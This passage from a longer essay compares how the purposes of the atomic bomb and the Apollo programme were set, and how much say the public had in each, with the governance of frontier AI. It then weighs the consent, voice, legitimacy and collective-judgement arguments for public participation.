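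Meanwhile Arthur Compton, who directed the project's laboratory in Chicago, wanted scientists to have a part in the decision. On 2 June he briefed his staff on the committee's findings, which led to the Franck Report, according to *The Manhattan Project*. James Franck, a Nobel laureate in physics, chaired the group, and the other six signatories were Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson, Eugene Rabinowitch, Glenn Seaborg, J. C. Stearns and Szilard.

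They dated their report 11 June and asked the government to treat the use of the bomb as a question of long-term national policy. Their argument went in steps:

1. Other countries understood the basic physics and could find uranium, so the American monopoly would last only a few years.
2. Having more bombs than a rival would not make the country safe, because a surprise attack could still destroy its cities.
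3. Safety therefore depended on an international agreement with real controls, and agreement depended on trust.
4. A surprise attack on Japan would destroy that trust, so America should first demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island.

Franck and colleagues thought America could still use the bomb on Japan after the demonstration if the United Nations and public opinion at home approved. If an agreement looked hopeless, they thought it better to reveal nothing for as long as possible, because a later start to the arms race would give America a longer lead.

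They also raised the issue of consent, calling themselves "a small group of citizens" who knew of a grave danger unknown to the rest of mankind. They doubted that Americans would support being the first to use the bomb if they understood its effects, and pointed to polls in which the public opposed using poison gas on Japan even to shorten the war. Some people thought taxpayers would expect a return on so much money, but the report argued that the public would understand keeping a weapon ready only for an extreme emergency.

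Compton sent the report to Stimson with his own doubts about it. The Interim Committee's scientific panel, made up of Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, replied on 16 June. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945), the panel wrote that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". It admitted that its members' colleagues disagreed with one another, and it wanted Russia, France and China to be told about the bomb before it was used. It also said that scientists had no special competence in the political, social and military problems the bomb raised.

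The panel had reason to doubt that a demonstration would work. Japan did not surrender at once even after the destruction of Hiroshima, so an explosion in a desert might well have failed. But the Franck group was mainly concerned about a postwar arms race, one of the political questions on which the panel claimed no competence. On 21 June the Interim Committee repeated its advice to use the bomb at the "earliest opportunity". Military censors later inked out parts of every copy of the Franck Report.

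Szilard tried once more, with a petition. In *Szilard petition, cover letter*, Szilard (1945) reminded colleagues that people were condemning ordinary Germans for failing to protest against the Nazis, and argued that the project's scientists would have less excuse for staying silent. The final version of the petition, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), is dated 17 July, the day after the first test explosion. Szilard and 69 others at the Chicago laboratory signed it, including senior physicists, research assistants and a technician. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, they asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding.

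According to Burr, Truman never saw the petition. He was already on his way to Europe. Officials later made lists that sorted the signatories into "Important" and "Not Important" and often noted when they had left the project. Gene Dannen, the researcher who published the text, infers from the lists' contents that they were for retaliation.

Asking the public probably would not have prevented the bombing of Hiroshima. In an August 1945 Gallup poll, 85% of Americans approved of the bombings. But they were asked after the bombs had been dropped, as the war was being won, and they knew little about radiation or the number of dead. Nobody knows how they would have answered in June if they had read the Franck Report.

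### How the public came in afterwards

The White House announced the bomb on 6 August 1945, the day the Army dropped it on Hiroshima. Six days later the government released the Smyth Report, an account of the project that left out its most sensitive secrets. Americans could then discuss the purpose of atomic energy for the first time.

Kenneth Royall and William Marbury had already drafted a bill for the War Department, and both attended the meeting of the Interim Committee (1945) on 19 July, before the public knew about the bomb. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the bill in October. The May-Johnson bill would have put atomic energy under a part-time commission, on which military officers could serve, and set heavy penalties for breaking security rules. May's committee planned a single day of hearings, with only supporters of the bill as witnesses.

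Many of the project's scientists were furious because they thought the bill would carry military control and wartime secrecy into peacetime and stifle research, though Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence initially supported it. Scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos formed a federation, went to Washington, and explained atomic energy to legislators and journalists. The protests won another day of hearings, and Truman gradually withdrew his support for the bill.

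Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December, after a new Senate committee that he chaired had begun public hearings. The bill proposed a full-time commission made up entirely of civilians. Labour unions, churches and educational groups joined the scientists' campaign, and many of their members wrote to Congress. The letters from non-experts count as public participation in the strict sense, which excludes the scientists' own lobbying because they were experts.

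Truman signed the resulting Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. Its opening section declares it the policy "of the people of the United States" that atomic energy should improve public welfare, raise the standard of living, strengthen free competition in private business and promote world peace. These aims come second to the "paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security".

This purpose was public, because it had been stated openly by elected representatives who could be voted out for it. The Act also set up a joint committee of 18 senators and representatives to oversee the new Atomic Energy Commission. Before licensing any civilian use, the commission had to report on the likely social, political, economic and international effects, and Congress then had 90 days in session to respond.

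But the Act did not define how many bombs would be enough. It also ranked defence above its other aims, which settled most conflicts between them in advance, because officials could nearly always argue that defence required more weapons. The public gained a say in how to manage atomic energy only after the decision to create it had been made.

### The attempt at international control

The Franck group had most wanted an international agreement, but the government was divided about even discussing one. In the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945), Byrnes recalled begging Stimson not to recommend international talks to Truman. Byrnes agreed with Groves that it was too early for talks.

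In March 1946 the State Department nevertheless published a detailed plan. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led the committee, and David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company, chaired its advisers, including Oppenheimer. The Acheson-Lilienthal report argued that inspectors could not reliably catch a country that used civilian atomic plants as a cover for weapons work. It therefore proposed that an international authority run the uranium mines and the dangerous plants, while countries kept safer activities, such as research with small reactors. If a country seized a dangerous plant, the others would see it and have time to react.

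The Franck Report had already proposed controlling uranium ore and treating nuclear fuel to make it harder to use in bombs. Nine months after the government classified those ideas, versions of them appeared in a public document.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added swift punishment for violators that no country could veto. Under the plan, America would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned and existing ones destroyed before controls began. Neither side would give way, and the talks failed. Ross counts Baruch's appointment among Truman's missteps, but a better negotiator would still have faced a Soviet government that distrusted inspection and was building its own bomb, which it tested in 1949.

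Much of the wartime secrecy also survived. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke while the Senate was working on McMahon's bill, and the bill's section on spreading information became one on controlling it. Under the final Act, almost all information about making atomic weapons was secret from the start unless the commission released it. Although Congress had set a purpose in public, officials again chose the next weapon, the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, mostly in private. In October 1949 the commission's scientific advisers secretly recommended against a crash programme to build it. The public found out about the debate largely because Senator Johnson let it slip on television. In January 1950 Truman ordered the work to continue, without publishing the advisers' reasons.

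### Should there be a Manhattan Project for AI?

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-like programme to develop AGI. The Department of Energy has since called on social media for a "new Manhattan Project" for AI, and the Genesis Mission order makes the same comparison.

The Manhattan Project is attractive as a model because it was fast. In December 1942 its leaders decided to build three huge plants at once, expecting at least one method to fail, and they had a working bomb less than three years later. But Chessen and Martell (2025) argue in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* that a secret military programme with a single use in mind is the wrong template for AGI, which would be a general-purpose technology with countless uses. The history supports them, since the project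 had one product and an obvious test, whether the bomb exploded, while people still disagree about what would count as AGI.

Secrecy is a weaker part of the model than it looks, because it hid the project from Germany and Japan but not from the Soviet Union. Pry points out that Soviet spies infiltrated the project and helped Moscow start its own crash programme. Groves had known since early 1943 that the Russians were trying to spy on it. Stalin's government learned more about the bomb than Engel, who sat on the subcommittee that funded it.

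Critics use the case as a warning. Common Dreams' *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* argues that wartime secrecy suppressed the scientists' dissent, and that the German threat had largely gone by the time the project gathered momentum. The argument about dissent is mostly right, although the Franck Report reached the War Department and got an answer. The argument about Germany relies on hindsight, because the Americans didn't know that German leaders had given up on a large bomb programme in 1942. The Franck group wrote that they had lived in "constant apprehension" until the last day of the war in Europe.

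Secrecy was also easier to justify then than it would be for a new AI project. An elected president had ordered it during a world war, and leaders of both parties had agreed to it. Common Dreams rightly points out that nobody today can cite a world war as an excuse or claim that the warnings about AI are secret. It proposes a global effort to democratise and demilitarise technology. The closest precedent for such an effort is the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, which failed even though the United States had published it and the world knew what the bomb had done to Hiroshima.

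A third group of writers objects to how people use the comparison. According to Glickman, Kak and Myers West, talk of an arms race makes any restraint on AI companies look unpatriotic, like blocking the Manhattan Project. People did use patriotism to stop questions in the 1940s, as Rayburn did with the reporter, but some of those questions were reasonable. Truman had tried to inspect the plutonium plant, and when he became president he had to learn in under an hour about a project he could have spent two years thinking about.

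Anyone who wants an AI Manhattan Project to beat China should also plan for losing the rival that justified it. By April 1945 Germany was no longer a competitor, but work on the atomic bomb continued with a new aim. Congress could specify in the law creating the AI project what must happen if China stops or falls far behind, and require its members to vote publicly before the project's purpose changes.

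## How the purpose of the Moon landing was decided, and how AI compares

President John F. Kennedy announced the goal of landing a man on the Moon to Congress on 25 May 1961, eight years before the Apollo programme achieved it. NASA, the American space agency, had not yet worked out how to do it. Everyone who paid for Apollo could know its purpose, whereas most of the legislators who funded the atomic bomb did not know what they were funding. But the public had little part in choosing the goal. A few officials settled on it in about five weeks, and pollsters rarely found that a majority of Americans thought it was worth the money.

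### A law with stated aims

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Congress responded by passing the law that created NASA, and President Eisenhower signed it on 29 July 1958. NASA's *National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958 (Unamended)* (1958) commits the country to using space peacefully and "for the benefit of all mankind". On its own, this commitment is as vague as the mission statements of today's AI companies.

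But Congress went on to list eight objectives, including expanding knowledge of the atmosphere and space, building vehicles that could carry living things, cooperating with other countries, and preserving America's role as a leader in space science and technology. A civilian agency would run everything except weapons and defence work, and the president would decide any unclear cases.

Congress also required the president to report to it every January, evaluating the past year's work by "the attainment of, or the failure to attain" the eight objectives. This check was limited because the president was evaluating his own administration and most of the objectives had no end point, but the report did go to elected legislators who controlled the funding. Under the Genesis Mission, the energy secretary reports to the president instead.

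The Act does not mention a Moon landing. That goal came from the White House.

### Five weeks in 1961

On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth. Kennedy considered a Moon landing soon afterwards, but the estimated cost of more than $20 billion put him off, according to *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities*. Within a week, CIA-backed Cuban exiles had landed at the Bay of Pigs and failed to overthrow Fidel Castro, which left Kennedy badly in need of a success.

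On 20 April 1961, Kennedy sent Vice President Lyndon Johnson a one-page list of questions. In *Memorandum for Vice President* (Kennedy, 1961), he asked whether America could beat the Soviets with a laboratory in space or a trip around the Moon, and whether any other programme promised "dramatic results in which we could win". He had already decided to race the Soviets and was looking for a goal that America could reach first.

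NASA's deputy head, Hugh Dryden, assessed the options in *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator*. He wrote that America had no chance of being first with a space laboratory for several people, because Soviet flights had already shown the necessary capability. With a determined effort, it might be first to send people around the Moon. Johnson also consulted generals, the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun and three business executives. *Evaluation of Space Program*, Johnson's reply of 28 April 1961, identified a Moon landing by 1966 or 1967 as the first dramatic project that America could win.

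Nobody consulted the public about the Moon landing, and there was no popular campaign for one. According to a case study from the National Defense University, space had not yet aroused much enthusiasm in the United States or abroad, or even in Kennedy.

In the May speech Kennedy asked the country to commit itself to "landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely to the earth" before the decade was out (JFK Library, 2020). He said no other space project of the period would be "more impressive to mankind" (DPLA, *International Politics*). He wanted an extra $7 billion to $9 billion over five years. He told members of Congress that the final judgment was theirs, and that every citizen should consider the matter carefully, because it would be better not to go at all than to go halfway.

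The goal was unusually easy to check. It had a place, a deadline and a requirement that the crew return safely. Anyone watching television could tell whether NASA had met it. Kennedy did not say under what circumstances the country should give up once it had started, but Congress would have a chance to end the effort every year.

### The yearly votes of money

At first Congress was enthusiastic. NASA's head, James Webb, told Kennedy in November 1962 that the House and Senate committees had backed the programme unanimously, as had the full House in a roll-call vote. Members knew the programme's aim and had a realistic estimate of its cost. Webb had originally told them it would cost between $20 billion and $40 billion. The final bill was about $25 billion in 1960s money, according to *Hundreds Demonstrated Against Poverty at Apollo 11 Moon Launch*.

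NASA's share of the federal budget peaked at about 4.4% in 1966, and Apollo took more than half of that. By then Congress had become uneasy. Scientific American describes Democrats who wanted to spend the money on social programmes and Republicans who wanted a smaller budget. Kennedy had asked for $5.7 billion for NASA for 1964, but Congress gave it $5.1 billion.

Congress also protected the purpose it had paid for. According to Arms Control Wonk (2012), Kennedy was interested in going to the Moon with the Soviets before and after his speech. He proposed a joint expedition at the United Nations in September 1963. That December, Congress barred NASA from spending its money on a joint landing with any other country unless Congress agreed. Legislators could impose this ban only because they knew what the programme was for.

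### What Kennedy said in private

Kennedy secretly recorded a meeting with Webb and other officials on 21 November 1962. The recording was not released until August 2001, according to NASA's *A Historic Meeting at the White House on Human Spaceflight* (2002). They discussed whether to give NASA about $400 million more, which might bring the landing forward by about six months.

Kennedy asked whether the landing was NASA's top priority, and Webb said it was one of the top priorities. Many scientists thought that understanding the space environment mattered more, and Webb preferred to aim for a broader "preeminence in space". Kennedy disagreed, saying in *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House* that the Soviet Union had made the Moon "a test of the system", and that everything NASA did should be tied to "getting onto the Moon ahead of the Russians". He pointed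 out that the government was spending $7 million on getting fresh water from salt water and $7 billion on space. He said he was "not that interested in space", so spending that much on it made sense only as a way to beat the Soviets.

Literary Hub's *The Political Drama That Almost Grounded Project Apollo* rightly puts this much-quoted remark in context. Kennedy also said that space research was good and deserved reasonable amounts of money, but he argued that knowledge alone could not justify a budget this large. By September 1963 he was less sure about the landing too. In another recording, described by the JFK Library (2011), he asked Webb why they should "spend that kind of dough to put a man on the moon", and worried that without a military use it would look like a stunt.

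Kennedy acknowledged the rivalry publicly, and his speech to Congress presented the landing as part of a worldwide battle between freedom and tyranny. But he also said, "this is not merely a race", and in private he struggled to find another reason that would justify the cost.

If the Soviets had landed in 1968 and the Americans in 1969, NASA would have met the goal Kennedy gave Congress but failed at the one he gave Webb. The public could check whether NASA had kept its promise, but that would not have shown whether it had served the president's purpose.

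The Americans did have a rival in the Moon race, though they couldn't be sure how close it was. Soviet leaders secretly approved a landing programme in 1964, and their giant Moon rocket exploded on its launch pad 17 days before the Americans landed. Arms Control Wonk therefore goes too far when it compares the Soviet Union with Nazi Germany, as a rival that turned out not to be competing. It argues that this became apparent within a few years of Kennedy's speech.

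### What Americans thought of it

Apollo rarely had majority support in polls, although many people remember it as hugely popular. *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (Launius, 2003) reviews polls from several organisations. A majority thought Apollo was worth its cost in only one of them, taken in July 1969, the month of the landing, when the figure was 53%. When pollsters asked whether the government should pay to send astronauts to the Moon, more than half said yes only in October 1965. Throughout the 1960s, between 45% and 60% thought the government was spending too much on space.

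Other polls suggest that people objected more to the cost than to going to the Moon. In a 1967 Harris poll reported by HuffPost, 54% said the $4 billion cost was not worth it and a third said it was. The public was almost evenly split on the landing itself, with 46% against and 43% in favour.

Opposition was also milder than these numbers may suggest. In the summer of 1965 a third of Americans wanted to cut the space budget and 16% wanted to raise it, so about half chose neither. Over the next three and a half years the share who wanted cuts rose to 40%, still a minority. The New Atlantis warns that pollsters asked irregularly and kept changing their wording, so small movements mean little. It is still fairly clear that many people thought Apollo cost too much, but few cared enough to make their representatives stop it. Launius calls this "general acquiescence" and concludes that the government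 went to the Moon for Cold War reasons rather than because the public wanted to go.

KEYT reports that 39% of Americans thought the Moon landing was worth the cost in 1970, and 64% thought so around its fiftieth anniversary. This rise is a weak reason for supporters of an ambitious AI programme to ignore unfavourable polls. By 2019 people were judging a success that others had paid for, and many respondents were too young to have wanted the money spent on something else at the time. Approval would not rise in the same way for a project that ended in disaster.

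### The critics

Apollo's critics were "few and ineffective", according to a book review in Issues in Science and Technology. The most prominent was Eisenhower, who had resisted a space race as president and kept criticising it in retirement. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni wrote the fullest attack, *The Moon-Doggle*, in 1964. He argued that the programme drew scientists away from more useful work and did nothing for unskilled people without jobs. His most important advice, according to Kirkus Reviews, was "Slow Down".

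Etzioni did not oppose spaceflight, but he argued that its real benefits were close to Earth, in things like weather satellites, and that spacecraft without crews were cheaper and safer (restated in *Obama's space*, Etzioni, 2008). He was largely right about the practical benefits, but probably wrong to doubt that a landing would impress the world, since more than half a billion people watched it. Readers in 1964 could weigh his argument because the goal and the budget were public, whereas Leo Szilard had to circulate his petition about the atomic bomb in secret.

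On 15 July 1969, the day before Apollo 11 took off, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy took his objection to the launch site, accompanied by poor Black families and two mule-drawn wagons. Smithsonian Magazine's *While NASA Was Landing on the Moon* puts the group at up to 150 people, though other accounts mention hundreds. Abernathy told Thomas Paine, who now headed NASA, that a fifth of the population lacked adequate food, clothing, shelter and medical care. He asked for places for ten families to watch the launch, NASA's support for the fight against poverty, and its engineers' help in tackling hunger.

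Paine answered that if NASA could solve poverty by not launching, "then we would not push that button". He recorded the conversation himself, and History News Network quotes his hope that Abernathy would "hitch his wagons to our rocket" and use the programme to spur the country on. Paine had a point, because cancelling the launch would not have recovered the money already spent, but the marchers were objecting to the choices that led up to it. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that Abernathy's colleague Hosea Williams said they did not oppose the Moon shot and had come to protest against "America's inability to choose human priorities". Most Americans agreed with them at least in part. Launius found that they generally preferred spending on pollution, job training and poverty to spending on human spaceflight.

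### When NASA asked citizens

Forty-five years later NASA tried asking a group of ordinary people what it should do. It was planning its Asteroid Initiative, which aimed to find and deflect asteroids that might hit the Earth, and to move an asteroid or a piece of one into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to visit. In 2013 the agency invited outside ideas, and ECAST, a network of universities, science museums and policy groups, offered to run public forums for under $200,000.

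*Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative* (Tomblin, Worthington and colleagues, 2015) describes the two forums that followed in November 2014, with 98 people in Phoenix and 88 in Boston. The organisers paid each participant $100 and limited the number of space professionals and enthusiasts, whose views NASA already knew. Participants received background reading in advance, and on the day they watched a planetarium show and short videos. They then talked in groups of six to eight with a trained facilitator while NASA experts answered technical questions. After each discussion, they voted and wrote down their reasons.

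The four sessions produced these results:

- **Finding asteroids:** 88% wanted telescopes in space, rather than the existing system or a larger network on the ground.
- **Deflecting them:** a nuclear explosion was the most common choice overall, although many people picked it reluctantly and only for the worst threats.
- **The mission to the Moon's orbit:** 76% preferred to pick up a boulder from a large asteroid (Option B), and 24% wanted to capture a small asteroid whole (Option A).
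- **Going to Mars:** 48% wanted astronauts to orbit the planet first, 35% wanted a permanent settlement and 17% a short landing.

The participants were not representative of Americans. More than half had a university degree, about twice the national share, and only 11.5% called themselves conservative, compared with 40% of the country. The vote for Option B was 62% in Phoenix and 91% in Boston a week later. Between the two votes, a European probe landed on a comet, which may have influenced the Boston group. The organisers warned against treating the results as national opinion. An online forum attracted too few people to analyse.

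NASA chose Option B in 2015. In *Designing Participatory Technology Assessments*, Kaplan, Farooque and colleagues (2021) say that the forums informed the decision, and that a NASA official later credited participants with influencing the creation of the agency's planetary defence office. Some of these researchers had run the forums, so they had an interest in finding an effect. The paper also calls the preference for Option B "nearly unanimous", which doesn't match the Phoenix vote.

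NASA officials were more guarded. In Issues in Science and Technology's *How Would You Defend the Planet From Asteroids?*, Jason Kessler, who ran the asteroid programme, says the forums' results were not among the final decision criteria, although NASA's leaders asked for a summary. Lindley Johnson, the planetary defence officer, had expected people to choose Option B. He would not call their support the deciding factor, but thought it might have "pushed" the option "over the threshold". The forums probably added some weight to an option that many at NASA already liked.

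The participants had no influence on whether to go. The mission was controversial among scientists in the summer of 2014, and Kessler's team decided to ask how to capture an asteroid and to avoid asking why. During the Mars session in one of the forums, a participant said, "I don't recall hearing a purpose for this." Another answered, "To be Earth-independent," and the table began a lively argument about why people should explore space at all. Tomblin and colleagues recommended that a future forum address that question directly.

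Taming Complexity's blog post *Why NASA's Asteroid Redirect Mission Failed* argues that the public came in too late, after others had set the mission's purpose. It also claims that Option B was useless for planetary defence, which was one of the participants' main reasons for choosing it. The second claim is too harsh, because NASA planned to use the boulder's extra weight to test whether a spacecraft's gravity could slowly pull the large asteroid off course. The complaint about timing is fair. The Asteroid Initiative had ended by 2017, and NASA never held another forum of this kind.

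### The bomb, Apollo and frontier AI

| | Atomic bomb | Apollo | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stated the aim | Roosevelt and a few advisers | Kennedy, to Congress | Company leaders and government officials |
| Was it public? | Not until August 1945 | Yes, from the start | Yes, but mostly too vague to check |
| Who voted the money | Congress, mostly without knowing the purpose | Congress, openly, every year | Nobody; companies and investors supply most of it |
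| Finishing point | A bomb before Germany had one, then victory over Japan | A man on the Moon and safely back by the end of 1969 | None |
| Share of US national output at the peak | About 0.4% | About 0.4% | About 2% in 2026, on a broad count |
| Who bore the risk | People in the target cities, then everyone living under the threat of nuclear war | Mainly the astronauts | Potentially everyone |
| Who could stop it | The president, or the few congressional leaders who knew | The president or Congress | Each company for its own work; governments for all of it |

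Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned a combined capital spend of roughly $650 billion for the year, mostly on data centres and the chips inside them. That is equal to about 2% of American national output, which is about $31 trillion. Some of the money goes to ordinary cloud computing or to buildings abroad, and much of the rest will run existing models for customers rather than train new ones. But the total leaves out salaries and other companies' spending. Even if only a quarter of it counted as frontier AI, the share of national output would still be slightly larger than Apollo's at its peak.

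Apollo would have run out of money if Congress had not voted to fund it each year, so its supporters had to keep making their case. Frontier AI is privately funded, so it continues unless a government steps in. Investors can refuse to fund it, but they judge whether they will get their money back, and a project can be very profitable for them and still be bad for everyone else.

Apollo and AI also differ in who bears the risks. Three astronauts died in a fire during a test in 1967, but they had volunteered and knew that spaceflight was dangerous. If Apollo had failed completely, other people would have lost money and some national pride. Most of the people who would suffer from an AI catastrophe have not volunteered, so in this respect AI is more like the atomic bomb.

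AI also has too many uses for a single goal like Kennedy's to cover. NASA developed the Saturn V rocket to send people to the Moon, whereas a company can sell the same AI model to a bank, a school and an army.

Apollo's clear end point is the hardest part of the program to copy. Once Apollo 11 had returned, the main argument for the spending was gone. NASA made five more landings, cancelled the last three it had planned, and has not landed anyone on the Moon since December 1972. AI companies have no equivalent end point. Even OpenAI's one dated goal, the automated researcher, would speed up the work rather than finish it.

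## Deciding whether the public should have a say

The United States built the atomic bomb without asking the public, and reached the Moon with very little public say in the goal. These cases don't settle whether the public should have a say in the purpose of frontier AI. Proponents of public participation make five main arguments. These support different kinds of participation, and an objection that refutes one may not apply to the others.

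### Consent to a shared risk

Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technologies "without the consent of the people". Lovely makes the same complaint about Amodei, who in his view chose to gamble with everyone's lives. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. It is wrong to expose people to a serious risk without their agreement.
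2. Companies that build frontier AI expose everyone to a serious risk.
3. Most people have not agreed to it.
4. So the companies should not continue without the public's agreement.

Much of the evidence for the second premise comes from the companies. Anthropic warned investors of existential risks. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) writes that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" without any assurance that its political systems are mature enough to use it. He also calls this transition inevitable. If he were right, asking for consent would be pointless. Karpf argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable.

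Some critics distrust AI companies' warnings of catastrophe. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) argues that such talk makes AI executives look like humanity's reluctant guardians and draws attention away from people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers under algorithmic surveillance. This is a good reason not to let the companies define the risk, but it doesn't answer the argument that they need the public's consent. If the warnings are true, the companies are endangering people who never agreed to it. Exaggerated warnings would also be a reason for someone else to decide, because the companies would be gaining authority by frightening people.

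The first premise is too strong. Every driver puts pedestrians at some risk without asking them. In 2003, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a better rule, that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Pedestrians benefit from ambulances and deliveries, and traffic law restrains drivers. AI companies promise benefits for everyone, but no comparable system yet guarantees people a share of them or limits the danger.

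Even with that repair, the argument can't require literal consent from everyone, since that would let one person block a decision for the whole world. A collective decision has to replace individual consent, and the people who lose the vote will still face a risk they rejected.

Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe is not agreeing to the construction of a much more powerful system. This is a problem for any defender of the companies who argues that the more than a billion people who use AI have consented to it. Many employees also use AI because their employers require it, and billions of people don't use it at all. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, points out that people can be free to choose among the options on a screen and still have very little influence over who sets those options.

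Delay has risks too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI can speed up medicine as much as he expects, a public that votes to wait is also deciding for patients who don't want to wait. The consent argument can therefore show only that a few executives shouldn't be the ones weighing those patients against everybody else, not that stopping is the safe default.

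Amodei worries that authoritarian states such as China may build powerful AI first. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares a country three years behind in powerful AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. If he is right, people who refuse the risk from American companies will instead face one from Chinese companies, which they won't have agreed to either.

This is a strong argument against one country stopping alone, but a much weaker one against asking the public, because voters can take China into account just as well as officials can. International negotiators would have to find out whether rivals would hold back if each could trust the others to do the same.

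### A voice for the people affected

Another argument, which doesn't depend on catastrophe, is that people should have a voice in decisions that significantly affect them. Frontier AI will significantly affect nearly everyone's work, schooling and public services, so nearly everyone should have a voice in decisions about it. Daly applies this to schools and public agencies. She thinks that before they sign an AI contract, they should publish its terms in plain language and let people question them. Morgan Currie of the University of Edinburgh reports hearing repeatedly in her research that people want a say in technologies that affect their daily lives, according to the university's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI, says report*.

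This principle has no obvious limit. The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that, taken strictly, it would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything, because nobody knows who a decision will affect until it is made. That conclusion is absurd for most decisions but close to right for the decision whether to build superintelligence, which is one reason the principle suits frontier AI better than it suits a town's parking rules.

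A more practical objection is that people already have a voice through the governments they elect. Legislators can hold hearings, hire experts and change course, and voters can remove them. This objection is strong when a legislature has taken up the question, but Congress has not taken up what frontier AI should be for, and U.S. elections give people in other countries no voice.

Still, the objection limits the principle, which shows only that people need some effective voice. A legislature might give its own citizens that voice, without any new institution, by openly debating the purpose of AI and voting on it.

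### Power that needs permission

According to the argument from legitimate authority, anyone who exercises great power over other people should be answerable to them. The leaders of AI companies are gaining such power, and the public can't overrule or dismiss them. So these leaders need either a public mandate or a public authority above them.

Austin holds a version of this view, and wants any future arrangement for governing AI to be representative, transparent and accountable. She quotes Altman as saying that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in exchange for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. His view may be reasonable, but he is making this trade on behalf of people who never chose him. Lovely notes that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind sat at the same table as the G7 leaders in June 2026. He asks readers to imagine an entrepreneur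 who had developed the first nuclear weapons and was merely open to governments having a say in their use.

The free-market reply is that inventors don't need a public mandate, since nobody voted on the refrigerator or the World Wide Web. The headline of Bolt (2026), in *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?*, states that "No One" elected Amodei and introduces an explanation of "Why That's OK". Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) also raises the suspicion that Amodei wants regulation that Anthropic can afford but some smaller competitors presumably can't.

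Freedom to innovate works well when people can avoid a product they dislike and courts can compensate anyone it injures. Neither protection would help after a disaster that killed millions. That is why companies already need permission to sell a new drug or run a nuclear reactor. Reason's suspicion is worth taking seriously, but it is an argument against letting companies write the rules. A public body whose members have no stake in any AI company would be less likely to favour one.

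The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich makes the most systematic case on the other side in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023). His target is the demand that more people should take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He has five objections:

- **Legitimacy:** the demand rests on weak grounds, because AI does not in general call for the kind of justification that political rule does.
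- **Redundancy:** existing institutions already govern much of what AI does.
- **Cost:** participation takes time and money, and the burden creates injustices of its own.
- **Moral short-sightedness:** a participating public will overlook some moral problems and create others.
- **Wrong remedy:** wider participation is a poor response to the injustices that motivate people to ask for it.

Himmelreich is convincing about most uses of AI. Software that sorts holiday photographs doesn't need approval from a public assembly, and attending one would take time that a parent with two jobs needs for other things. But his objection about legitimacy is unconvincing when a decision would bind everyone, as the decision to build superintelligence would. His objection about redundancy assumes that some institution is already handling the matter, and no elected body has yet taken up this decision. The burden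 of participation is also easier to justify for one important question than for hundreds of small ones.

He would make the agencies and officials who carry out collective decisions more democratic, rather than leave AI to the companies. This may well be better than more public meetings for setting rules on testing or liability. It is less helpful for choosing the purposes of AI development, because an agency can't carry out a purpose until someone gives it one.

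### Whether diverse groups judge better

Landemore has long defended democracy as a way to make good decisions. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), she argues that a large group of people who think differently can outperform a small group of similar experts, because its members notice different things and their mistakes partly cancel out. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

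The cancelling of mistakes has an exact form. If *t* is the true answer, *g* is each person's guess and *c* is the average guess, then:

(*c* − *t*)² = average of (*g* − *t*)² − average of (*g* − *c*)²

The squared error of a group's average guess equals the average of the individual squared errors minus the spread (variance) of the guesses. Suppose three people guess how many of a hundred local jobs AI will replace, and the right answer is 10. They guess 4, 12 and 17. Their squared errors average about 29.7, and the variance of their guesses is about 28.7. The difference is 1, which is the squared error of their average guess, 11.

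The equation is always true, but it doesn't guarantee a good answer. If everyone believes the same false story about AI, their guesses will cluster around the wrong number. Voting has the same weakness. If each of 101 voters independently has a 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84% of the time, but if each has a 45% chance, that falls to about 16%.

One objection to giving the public a say is that most people know too little about AI. The philosopher Jason Brennan argued in *Against Democracy* (2016) that citizens have a right to competent decisions and that most voters know too little to provide them. Most people can't explain how a language model works, let alone estimate how likely it is to escape human control. The usual reply is that participants can learn, and citizens' assemblies spend much of their time on teaching. This answers the objection for an assembly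 of a hundred people, but not for a snap referendum or an opinion poll.

Landemore's critics and supporters should both accept that the equation applies only to questions with a true answer. There is a true answer to how many jobs AI will replace, but there may not be one to whether curing cancer sooner is worth the risk. So the case for diverse judgement is stronger for forecasting AI's effects than for choosing its purpose.

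### Questions of value

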